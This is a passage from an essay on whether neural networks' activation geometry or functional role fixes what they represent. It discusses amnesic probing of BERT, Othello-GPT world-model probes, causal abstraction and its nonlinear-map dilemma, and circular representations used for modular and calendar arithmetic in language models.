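The four-picture network shows why they had to repeat the removal, and why they needed a control. Suppose the first probe for "animal" relies on the second unit. Removing that direction changes the dog's vector from (2, 1.2) to (2, 0) and the truck's from (0, 3) to (0, 0), and every output stays the same. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about animals. A second probe would find the first unit, and removing that direction too would put every picture at (0, 0), so the network would call everything "not animal". But removing any two independent directions from a two-dimensional space would have done the same damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of removing equally many random directions:

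| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. The evidence that BERT uses information is strongest for part of speech, because removing it reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did, and accuracy returned when the researchers supplied the missing tags and retrained the output step. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important. Removing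 them lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it nearly as much, so the evidence is much weaker than the drop suggests.

The result for phrases applies only to BERT's last layer, and an earlier layer could already have used the phrase boundaries. In that test, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it.

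*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original removal method was too imprecise. In two of its three test cases, removing random directions harmed the models more than removing the property did. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed this comparison with random directions in every case, and the models recovered better when the researchers restored the property. Amnesic probing is therefore still in use, but with more precise removal methods than in 2020.

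### Harding's criteria

Harding combines decoding and intervention into a standard for saying that a layer's activation vectors represent a property. There are three criteria:

1. *Information.* The vectors carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* A vector could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

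Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The test for information is whether a probe succeeds on new inputs.

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher changes a vector so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a predictable way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has probably affected tense, and the worse output is not evidence that the model used grammatical number.

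The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the model. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the vector until probes classify the word as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The simplest way to change a vector is to swap in one from another input (an interchange intervention), but this assumes the other input's vector is correct. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes close equivalents of Harding's first two criteria and treats the third as redundant for its purposes.

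A probe on the first unit classifies the car under the shaggy cover, whose vector is (1.1, 2), as an animal. Lowering that unit to 0.5 corrects both the probe's classification and the network's output, so by Harding's test the vector misrepresented the car. But a probe on the second unit classified the car correctly all along. Harding therefore counts only probes that could plausibly stand in for later processing, and suggests that they should usually be linear and no bigger than necessary. Both of these probes are linear and equally small. Harding leaves room for further constraints, but here we can tell which probe to trust only from the readout weights. So the criteria start with positions in activation space but depend on functional role to determine which positions matter.

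Harding also explains why the original version of amnesic probing only approximates the test for use. Removing the directions for one property may damage another property, because their directions can overlap. A nonlinear probe may also still detect the removed property when a linear probe can't.

### Othello-GPT

Researchers have run the most thorough tests of what information can be decoded from a network, and whether the network uses it, on Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves from transcripts of games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which turns the trapped discs over to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed many times since they were placed.

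In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network with 512-dimensional activation vectors on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, which is good evidence that the trained network, not the probe, was computing the board state.

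To test for use, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation vectors at five successive layers until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the vectors were left alone. For altered boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are a demanding test because they can't have appeared in the network's training. When Li and colleagues altered one square at a time, the squares with the largest effect on a predicted move were the ones that made it legal. This is the kind of specific effect that Harding's test for use requires.

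The board seemed to have a nonlinear representation until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
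| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Whether a representation looks linear depends partly on which property the researcher looks for. Suppose the value along some direction is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc, the value is then 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so it averages about 0 over a whole game, as it does for a white disc. To recover the disc's colour, a probe would have to multiply this value by another that encodes whose turn it is, but a linear probe can only compute weighted sums.

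With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the added vector, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

These results are better evidence that Othello-GPT uses information about individual squares than that it has a coherent model of the game. The probes were 99.6% accurate per square, but a board has 64 squares, so if errors were independent, the whole board would be right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time. Nanda and colleagues also found that the probes became less accurate towards the end of a game. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, so the network can't always have derived the moves from the board. The researchers suggest that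 simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, since most of those are then legal. The network still used the board late in the game, however, because changing its representation of the board still changed the moves, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. In Othello, this means that applying a move to the represented board would give the representation of the next board. The interventions on squares test one board at a time, so they don't establish this. Nanda and colleagues did find a direction for whether a move has just turned a disc over, and subtracting it changed the predictions in roughly the right way. But the network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move after another. It must compute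 each board some other way, and nothing guarantees that applying a move to one represented board would give the next.

The evidence about geometry has a similar gap. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weight vectors for the 64 squares, the vectors were arranged somewhat like the squares on the board, and the arrangement was more jumbled for an untrained network. This looks like a structural correspondence, but the interventions did not change how the directions were arranged, so the network could still be using them as 64 separate detectors.

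### Clear geometry with little effect

In Othello-GPT, the directions that the probes found also controlled the output. A study of numbers from March 2026 found much less agreement between the two. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, gave six language models sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", with different numbers in them. Cacioli averaged the activation vectors for each number and compared the distances between them with two formulas:

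D₁(x, y) = |log x − log y|

D₂(x, y) = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits, and D₁(x, y) otherwise

The second formula fitted better in all six models, at every layer chosen for the main analysis. So 9 and 10 are further apart than expected from their sizes. The step between them was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers. There was no such jump at 15, or between temperatures that people call cold and hot.

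On Churchland's account, we should expect this kind of stretching where a network has learned a category. Yet only two of the models switched their answers near the boundary when asked whether a number had one digit or more. The stretching apparently came from how people write numbers, and most of the models couldn't report the category it marked.

Cacioli then tested whether the distinction affected behaviour, using one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at five layers. A probe found the direction separating numbers below 10 from the rest. Cacioli pushed the activations along it while the model judged which of two numbers was larger, and measured the change in confidence, meaning the gap between the scores of the two answers:

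| Layer | Change in confidence | Average change for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The geometry was clearest in layers 16 to 27, where the push had almost no effect. The effect was 35 times larger at layer 5 than at layer 16. The push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8, so directions for the same distinction had opposite roles at different depths. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a similar split between early and late layers for the size of numbers. The two models in that study also had orderly geometries for time and space but did no better than chance when comparing times or places.

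Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry isn't the one that performs the computation. One plausible reason is that each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so information that early layers have already used can remain decodable many layers later.

But the experiment used only models with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The comparison task was so easy that Llama got at least 99.9% of answers right, so only its confidence was left to measure. That confidence was typically about 8, so even the push at layer 5 changed it by less than a tenth. The task also doesn't require a model to classify numbers by their digits, so the category direction may never have mattered much to it.

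### Why a failed intervention is weak evidence

Suppose an engineer duplicates the first hidden unit of the four-picture network and gives each of the two units a readout weight of 0.5. The cat's total is still 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Setting either unit to 0 lowers the total to 1, which is just enough for "animal". A researcher who tested the units one at a time would find that neither affected the label for any of the four pictures, and might conclude that the network used neither. But setting both to 0 would change the labels for the cat and the dog.

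Trained networks can have backups too. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer sometimes restored it, and the change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to intervene at several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that the network may repair itself, or that information from earlier layers may still reach the output. If they had changed only one layer at a time, as Cacioli did, they might have concluded that the network didn't use the board.

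The change can also be badly chosen. Harding points out that removing the information one probe relies on may leave a different version of it that later processing uses. A change that is too large can move the vector far from anything the network normally produces and cause strange behaviour.

Cacioli's pushes may have been too small in the later layers. The length of each push was proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector, and a probe needs smaller weights when the groups it separates are further apart. Suppose the probe has to output 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If the groups are 2 apart, a weight of 0.5 is enough, and a push of that length covers a quarter of the gap. If they are 10 apart, the weight is 0.1, and the push covers a hundredth of the gap. Distances between activation vectors often grow with depth in transformers, so the later pushes could have been much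 smaller relative to the gap. Random pushes of the same length also had less effect in later layers. Pushes along the category direction still had 11 to 34 times the effect of random ones there, which is hard to explain if later processing doesn't use that direction at all.

For these reasons, an intervention that works is usually better evidence than one that fails. An intervention is unlikely to produce the legal moves for an impossible Othello board by accident, but it can have no effect for many reasons. A failure is stronger evidence when the same method has worked elsewhere in the network, as Cacioli's did at layer 5, provided the changes were comparable. A fairer comparison would push the activations across the same fraction of the gap at every layer, and also change layers 16 to 27 together, in a task that depends on the number of digits.

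## Whether functional role can be identified without geometry

A researcher who intervenes on a layer has to choose which part of it to change. If functional role fixes content, causes and effects should be enough to identify the right part. Researchers could try different parts and keep the one that behaves as the state in question should. Causal abstraction is the most exact version of this idea, but it works only with an assumption about how a layer's vectors are arranged.

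### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a network and a simpler algorithm, which consists of variables that each depend on earlier ones. As Geiger and colleagues define it, the relation requires a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(network run with intervention i) = algorithm run with intervention ω(i)

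for every intervention i that ω covers. Translating the result of an intervention has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Most tests use interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copies the value of one part from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The researcher then does the same with the matching variable in the algorithm. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

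Suppose the task is to add three numbers, x, y and z. One algorithm computes S = x + y and then S + z. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 8), S is 3 in the base and 9 in the source, so copying the source's S into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. Another algorithm computes y + z first and then adds x. The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. An interchange intervention can, because copying the source's y + z into the base run gives 1 + 13 = 14 instead of 12.

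Here are three networks that add the numbers, each with two hidden units and no activation function:

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Readout weights | Base vector | Source vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | S | z | 1 and 1 | (3, 3) | (9, 8) |
| Mixed | 2S − z | S + 2z | 0.2 and 0.6 | (3, 9) | (10, 25) |
| Total | S | S + z | 0 and 1 | (3, 6) | (9, 17) |

All three output 6 for the base and 17 for the source. In the plain network, copying the first unit gives (9, 3) and an output of 12, so that unit matches S. In the mixed network, copying the first unit gives 7.4 and copying the second gives 15.6, so neither matches. But a combination of the two does, because (2h₁ + h₂)/5 = S, where h₁ and h₂ are the units' activities. Similarly, (2h₂ − h₁)/5 = z. Switching from h₁ and h₂ to S and z rotates the axes and rescales them uniformly. If the researcher makes this switch, copies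 S and converts back, the vector becomes (15, 15) and the output is 3 + 9 = 12.

Trained networks are usually more like the mixed one. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned a version of their matching task with two pairs of objects. Researchers found no group of hidden units that matched an algorithm judging each pair separately, but they found a match after rotating the hidden space. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

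### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The inputs must be countable, as all possible texts are. Each input must produce a different state in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

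Suppose a network for adding three numbers has a hidden layer that gives every input its own vector. The proof constructs a map that converts each vector into new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The researcher then declares one coordinate to be S. Copying that coordinate from a source run on (4, 5, 8) into a run on (1, 2, 3) creates a combination that no input produces, because one coordinate identifies (4, 5, 8) and the others identify (1, 2, 3).

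This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so nothing determines which hidden vector the map should convert it back into. The coordinates encode that S is 9 and z is 3, so the map can assign the combination to a vector for which the network outputs 12. A different map, for the algorithm that starts with y + z, can assign it to a vector for which the network outputs 14. The same network then matches both algorithms. In effect, each map contains the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen vector into an output.

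The theorem needs to assume that the network solves the task, because an ordinary run passes through the map and back unchanged, including any mistakes. But after a swap, the map determines the vector, so it can produce correct answers even if the network normally gets them wrong. Sutter and colleagues showed this in experiments that used reversible neural networks as maps and trained them to maximise agreement after swaps. On the task with two pairs of objects, they got over 80% agreement with a network whose weights were still random, although guessing would be right about half the time.

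They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but the nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with randomly initialised models of every size. The maps could also align the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately.

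The largest of these models began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect agreement throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests that linear maps are more sensitive to what the network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task too.

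Geiger and colleagues emphasise that such maps are hard to learn in practice. In the experiments with pairs, that was true of only one of the three algorithms, the one whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first object. Agreement stayed around 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

### Limiting the maps

If every network implements every algorithm, the claim that a state has the role of S is uninformative about the network. Claims about functional role therefore need to limit which maps are allowed, usually to linear ones. This limit is a geometric assumption, because if a layer encodes S linearly, the vectors for inputs with the same value of S lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different values are parallel.

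This falls well short of what Churchland needs, because it doesn't determine distances or angles. Distributed alignment search, however, normally allows only rotations, which do depend on angles. In the total network, a general linear map can recover z by subtracting the first unit from the second. Copying S then changes the base vector to (9, 12), and the output is 12, as the algorithm requires. No rotation can do this, because increasing S moves the vector along (1, 1) and increasing z moves it along (0, 1), and these directions aren't at right angles. The only direction unaffected by z is that of the first unit, and copying the value along it leaves the output at 6.

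The total network does not seem to use x + y on its way to the answer, since its readout ignores the first unit. But an invertible linear change to the plain network's hidden layer, with a compensating change to the readout, produces the total network. If such changes preserve content, S has to be treated the same way in both networks. Claiming that only the plain network uses S requires treating individual units as real parts of a network. That is easier to justify when an activation function acts on each unit separately, but neither of these networks has one.

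Requiring maps to generalise could be a less arbitrary limit. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and agreement was low when they tested their learned maps on sentences with names not in the training set. Geiger and colleagues expect a good explanation to extend to new cases. They cite an experiment in which researchers used linear maps to find the variables a language model used to decide whether a price was between two numbers. Finding these variables helped the researchers predict how well the model would do on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

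Generalisation can be tested without reference to geometry, which makes it attractive to a functional theorist. But it comes in degrees. Sutter and colleagues' maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so whether they pass depends on how different the new inputs have to be. If linear maps tend to generalise better, it is probably because the vectors for new inputs continue a regular pattern. Geometry would then help explain why the test works, even though the test doesn't assume it.

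Another limit could come from what the network's own readout can extract. Geiger and colleagues note that later processing can probably read linearly decodable information easily. This is a functional reason to prefer linear maps, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. But several later layers together can extract information that one weighted sum can't. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Those networks use this information, although a linear map would miss it. A limit based on the readout would therefore have to vary with the layer and the network.

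### Pathways that are normally inactive

A linear map that generalises can still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using the same kind of sentence about two people. Earlier research had found that some components in the model's seventh and eighth layers signal which name appears twice, and that later components use this signal to choose the other name. The eighth layer's MLP, a block of hidden units, lies between the two groups of components but contributes almost nothing to the choice.

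Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in this MLP that carried the signal. They also searched the running total of the layers' outputs. They swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name:

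| What they copied | From the MLP | From the running total |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, without the part later processing ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Like NETtalk's hidden layer, the MLP has many such independent directions, at least 2,304 out of 3,072.

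A small network from the paper shows how this is possible. It copies its input x using three hidden units with activities (x, 0, x) and readout weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but its activity is always 0. The third unit alone produces the output. Suppose we take the activity along the direction halfway between the first two units from a run with input 5 and copy it into a run with input 3. The hidden vector changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third unit. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap turned that difference into activity in the second unit.

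Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, so this kind of generalisation doesn't rule out the problem. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and a random MLP is unlikely to have contained the signal.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu and others, who argued that a genuine representation doesn't have to be at right angles to the directions that later processing ignores, so relying on such a direction doesn't make an effect illusory. The plain network for adding three numbers supports this. Suppose the base is again (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 1, 1). The hidden vectors are then (3, 3) and (5, 1), and both outputs are 6. Copying the first unit gives 5 + 3 = 8, as it should. But the output stays at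 6 if we copy the whole vector, or only the part of the first unit's direction that affects the output. On this pair, the unit that most obviously holds x + y looks just as illusory as the MLP direction.

Makelov and colleagues make the related concession that the distinction between the misleading direction and the third unit is artificial in their small network, because a rotation of the hidden layer would give the direction the unit's role. In GPT-2, however, the rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the running total, which are separate parts of the model. The reply is right that their tests aren't decisive by themselves, but the random weights and the earlier research are strong evidence that this particular direction was misleading.

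Comparing a direction's effect with the whole layer's isn't decisive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than copying the whole layer (140.7% versus 123.6%).

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that are active in ordinary processing. Suppose one direction in a layer separates inputs into groups by some property, and another direction changes the output. The paper proves that if the groups are far enough apart and compact enough, an invertible linear map can join the two directions into a single variable, even if the network never connects them. In a grammar experiment on a Pythia model, the paper found a map on which copying the gender of a subject changed the verb, as if "man" required "is" and "woman" required "are".

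In a more realistic case, Llama-3.1-8B added two-digit numbers, and the proposed variable was whether to carry a one. Rotations couldn't match it well, but adding a further linear change to just two dimensions produced a good match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed those two dimensions, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model wasn't using the variable to add, but it isn't conclusive because the model may have had a backup.

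The researchers identified such cases by plotting the two dimensions. In the misleading cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs. The positions of the vectors therefore helped them decide whether a causal role was genuine. But the paper has no general definition of when two directions are causally independent. In the grammar case, it relies partly on the fact that gender and verb number are unrelated in English.

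### What causal roles leave open about representation

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limit on maps, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. They still think this minimal notion of implementation is useful, because researchers can use each map to control the network. For example, to find out what would happen if S were 9, researchers can make the change the map specifies, and the network will produce the algorithm's answer. But Geiger and colleagues think it would be a mistake to assume that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

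On their account, it is natural to say that a part of a network inherits content from the variable it implements. If the inputs to the matching task already represent faces and the output already represents an answer, a state can represent that two faces have the same expression by playing the role of that judgment in the algorithm. They don't commit to the stronger view that content consists only in causal role.

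The vehicle of this content can be abstract. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task that resembles the total network. One part records whether the shapes match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Under a suitable map, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares two judgments of sameness. But changing the judgment about shapes requires replacing the functions that several parts of the circuit compute, not just setting one part to a new value. They therefore identify the vehicle by the operations that put the circuit into the relevant state, since it can't be a region of activation space. They think the circuit does, in a sense, represent that the shapes are the same.

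Geiger and colleagues doubt that such a representation would explain much, because a system's response to unfamiliar inputs and further training depends on how the system itself processes and learns. If a new pair of symbols doesn't put the right vehicle into the right state, knowing the algorithm won't help explain the response. They conclude that representations understood purely through their causal role are not enough to explain how a system responds to new inputs or training. They expect the right limit on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, and don't conclude that the maps must be linear.

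## Cases where the shape of a representation does computational work

Researchers often restrict maps to linear ones because they expect language models to store concepts as directions in activation space. They call this expectation the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. Each concept has its own direction, and an activation vector is a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength:

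**h** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + f₃**v**₃ + …

Here **v**ᵢ is the direction for concept i, and fᵢ is its strength, which is 0 for most concepts on any one input.

A single direction suits a concept that is either present or absent, or that comes in degrees, but it suits the days of the week badly because a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbouring days furthest apart. Engels and colleagues still treat a representation as a sum of concepts' contributions, but they let a single concept occupy two or more dimensions, provided that these don't split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude, for example, might split into two separate concepts because they vary independently. The two coordinates of a point on a circle don't vary independently. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin and the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0. The circle still lies in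 a flat plane, so it conflicts with the linear representation hypothesis only on the number of dimensions a concept can occupy.

Curves also let a network represent many values in few dimensions while keeping the vectors short. Suppose a network has to represent 150 values with vectors at least 1 apart. Along a line that starts near the origin, the last vector would be about 150 long, which causes trouble in transformers because they repeatedly rescale vectors to a standard length. Giving each value its own dimension would keep the vectors short but use 150 dimensions. A circle needs only two dimensions and a radius of about 24, and a curve that twists through a few more dimensions can keep the vectors even shorter.

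The training data may also favour curves. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from a company that sells interpretability, explains that neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns the statistics of text arranges the months in a loop. If so, the loop could exist even if the model never calculates with it.

### Adding by rotation

A model might calculate with a circle because turning is a way of adding. If the seven days are spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0°, Friday is at about 205.7°. Adding four days means turning by another 205.7°, which gives 411.4°, or 51.4° after subtracting a full turn, and that is Tuesday's position. The same turn adds four days from any starting point, so the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

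A network can store an angle as two activities, its cosine and its sine, and combine two angles with these identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For Friday plus four days, a and b are both 205.7°, with a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of −0.434. The identities give 0.812 − 0.188 ≈ 0.62 and 0.391 + 0.391 ≈ 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4°. Weighted sums alone can't multiply two activities, but attention and hidden units can approximate the products.

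The readout can then give each day c the score

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

This is a weighted sum, with cos c and sin c as the fixed weights for day c. Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday each score 0.62, and every other day scores less than 0.

Small networks trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, represent numbers as points on circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer trained on this task. The fixed number was 113, according to the summary of their work in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). The network used five circles at once, and consecutive numbers were a different angle apart on each.

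One circle might not be enough to single out the right answer. If 113 numbers are spaced evenly around it in order, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so when the right answer scores 1, the answers next to it score 0.998. On a circle where each step is 40 times as large, about 127°, those neighbours score −0.61. Adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the network's readout had about ten independent directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, and that its hidden units computed cos(a + b) and sin(a + b) at each speed. Replacing parts of the network with the exact formulas never consistently reduced performance and sometimes improved it.

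The circles explain why this network, trained on only some pairs of numbers, gets the others right. Once training has put every number at the right angle, the same formulas combine any two angles, including those of pairs the network hasn't seen. A complete list of the network's causes and effects, with one entry for each of the 113² = 12,769 pairs, would be accurate but wouldn't explain why the network gets new pairs right.

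But the circles don't determine which algorithm the network uses. Engels and colleagues note that networks with circular representations can also add by a different method, called the "pizza"; the method based on the identities is called the "clock". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a network can use several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the training settings affect which mechanism a network learns.

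Finding the shape can also require knowing the function. Researchers had concluded that networks trained on modular multiplication used a less orderly method, because no small set of speeds stood out. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the order appears when the numbers are sorted by exponent rather than by size. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2) and 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6). Their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Multiplying therefore amounts to adding exponents, which the network does on circles.

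### Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for circles in language models not trained specifically on arithmetic. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. By grouping similar directions in that list, they found circles for the days of the week and the months, in calendar order, in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B.

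They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle isn't enough for a model to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the vector for the starting day or month in the two models that could do the task. They moved its position on the circle to that of a different day or month, and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the corresponding answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They also moved Mistral's vector to points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, and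 found that the model's answer depended on the point's angle.

These interventions are strong evidence that later processing reads the day from the circle, but weaker evidence that it adds by rotating around the circle. A model that used the angle only to identify Friday, and then looked up or calculated the answer in some other way, would have produced the same results.

### Llama's base-10 addition

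*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that at least one model does use another method. When asked, for example, "What month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February.

The model got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, so that the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% right when the sum was larger. The corresponding figures for days of the week were 95% and 65%. These errors suggest that the model wasn't simply rotating around a circle, since a rotation should be as accurate from December to January as between any other two consecutive months.

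The circle is also missing where the addition happens. Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues found that, at the last position in the question, the starting month and the number of months to add were still separate just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer was present just after it. A probe could recover a circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model, but it couldn't reliably recover one for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

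To find out what the model had at layer 18 instead, they copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary sums. Copying from "six months after August" should produce 14 if the model had added the numbers, and February if it had moved around a circle of months. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. Copying from questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the numbers in the question, though both sums are at the same point on a circle of months. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a month question, tended to produce February.

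Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2% of its MLP, that do most of the adding. They turned off either these units or all the others in the MLP:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 units on | The 28 units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days (adding 1 to 7) | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months (adding 1 to 12) | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Hours (adding 1 to 24) | 93% | 81% | 51% |
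| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% |

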